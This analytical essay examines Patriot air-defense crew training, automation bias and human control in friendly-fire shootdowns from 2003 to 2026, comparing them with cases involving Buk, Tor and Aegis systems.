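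The interviewees' backgrounds suggest slight progress. By 2009 the branch had decided to put experienced warrant officers back into the Patriot vans, and some of the warrant officers in the study were serving as tactical control officers or tactical directors. Still, the soldiers interviewed as operators had far less experience than the trainers and evaluators. They averaged 2.9 years, about as long as an American air traffic controller needs to qualify, but that includes all their work with Patriot, even maintenance and moving equipment.

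Drzymala and colleagues also looked ahead to the Army's integrated air and missile defense system, which connects Patriot with other sensors and missiles. They watched three days of its operational testing but do not report what they saw. Operators in such a network have more equipment to understand, so the problem that soldiers ranked highest could become harder. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the programs developing Patriot's successors still left most of the serious evaluation until late, as Patriot's program had.

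### Comparisons with other air defense systems

Bode and Watts describe Patriot as part of an international pattern. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems, and many of these systems have automated features that took over operators' tasks one by one. Bode and Watts argue that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often have too little time to deliberate, and each task handed to the machine reduces what people mean by control. Armed forces then come to see the smaller human role as normal without debating whether it should be.

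Hawley had described a similar drift inside one branch of the US Army. Bode and Watts also claim that it happened in many countries and influences what governments will accept in future weapons. Their main evidence is a catalog of the systems' automated features. It shows what the machines can do, but it is weaker evidence of how crews use them or what officials have come to consider normal.

The closer case studies are more useful for understanding the 2003 shootdowns. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. The launching vehicle was apparently working without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. According to Iranian officials, the crew had about 10 seconds to interpret the data and could not reach its superiors.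 The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also cut off from most outside information.

These similarities suggest that isolation is dangerous for a crew regardless of its training or nationality. They do not show how dangerous isolation is, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. A fair estimate would also include isolated crews that held their fire.

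Bode and Watts rely heavily on Hawley for their discussion of Patriot, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. They also write that Patriot's targeting algorithm was "trained on a data set" that was too general. The British inquiry had criticized the classification criteria as too broad, but it did not suggest that the software had learned them from data.

Later sources contain two pieces of evidence about the 2003 crews that Hawley's accounts lack. One is in Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, which identifies the person who decided to fire at the Tornado as a 22-year-old second lieutenant "fresh out of training". The rank of one of the soldiers involved is therefore public, and it supports Hawley's claim that inexperienced people held key positions.

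The other is a CBS News interview with a reporter who had been embedded with Patriot batteries. The reporter said operators were seeing false ballistic missiles on their screens. Some corresponded to no real object, and others were friendly American aircraft. The operators wondered whether a given target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination".

If this is accurate, there were other false missile labels in the war besides the two fatal errors, and some crews doubted what they saw. That counts against the strongest version of the claim that Patriot crews trusted the system without question. The passage omits the number of false targets and what stopped a launch in the other cases. It also leaves unclear whether the operators became doubtful only after the Tornado's loss, when they would have had good reason to.

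In a 2024 study of automation bias, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air defense system. The comparison adds Navy evidence to a record that otherwise comes almost entirely from the Army, and it highlights how an organization's doctrine and training can encourage or restrain the bias.

The Navy's own record shows why such a comparison needs care. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and that operators had misread some of its information. Bode and Watts note that some analysts classify the case as too little trust in a machine, the opposite of the diagnosis for Patriot. The research that followed led the Navy to change the Aegis displays. In December 2024 another Navy cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025)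 reports that a command investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error. The Navy had invested in the human side of its weapons after the *Vincennes*, but evidently still sent out a poorly prepared crew a generation later.

### Crews and friendly fire in 2025 and 2026

Terrill (2026) reports in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* that the Army was creating an enlisted specialty, Air and Missile Defense Systems Repairer, due to start on 1 October. It covers Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. An Army spokesman described it as a merger of two existing specialties. Soldiers in one operate and maintain Patriot's launchers, and the other provides the enlisted console operators.

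The effect on crews depends on details that the announcement leaves unclear. The Army was looking for about 300 volunteers, and a single battery needs about 90 soldiers, so the new specialty probably could not replace both old ones at once. If the new specialty takes repair work away from console operators, they could spend more time learning to fight an air battle. In 2006, more than half of their initial course dealt with maintenance. If the Army instead expects the same soldiers to operate and repair two different systems, they will have less time for that training.

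The force was also very busy. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*, from August 2026, describes the largest air and missile defense fight in the country's history. A companion article, *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts*, gives the high pace of operations as one reason the Army was changing its strategy. Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training* covers an earlier report by Congress's auditor, which found that slow repairs were holding up soldiers' training while more than half the Patriot force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to deploy.

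War gives crews experience that no course can provide, but that experience may be one-sided. An operator who watches the computer correctly identify dozens of real missiles learns a lot about real missiles but little about spotting a false one. The laboratory research that Hawley's team cited in 2005 suggests that operators would trust the system more after such a run of successes. It is not known whether this happened to American crews in 2026.

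In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters in the most serious friendly-fire incident of that war. Patriot may have been involved. All six crew members ejected safely. The cause was under investigation, according to the US military statement in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”*.

Early accounts disagreed about which weapon was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a general consensus that it was a Kuwaiti Patriot, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. Neither government had explained how the mistake happened when the article appeared, although its headline blames AI. Until investigators identify the weapon and describe what its operators saw and did, the incident is not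 evidence for or against automation bias. If it was a Patriot, the crew was Kuwaiti, so the incident would also be little evidence about the US Army's training, beyond whatever instruction the Americans had provided.

An earlier case may also involve a foreign crew. According to a DefenseMirror headline of 30 August 2024, Ukraine was investigating whether friendly fire from a Patriot had brought down one of its F-16s. Such an investigation first establishes whether a Patriot fired the missile, then whether the crew, the software or the communications were at fault.

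*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American F-16 went down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 after another American aircraft shot at it by mistake, and that the pilot ejected. Because the shot came from an aircraft, this is not a Patriot case. The Pentagon announced the cause two days later and said it would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call such events "incorrect targeting".
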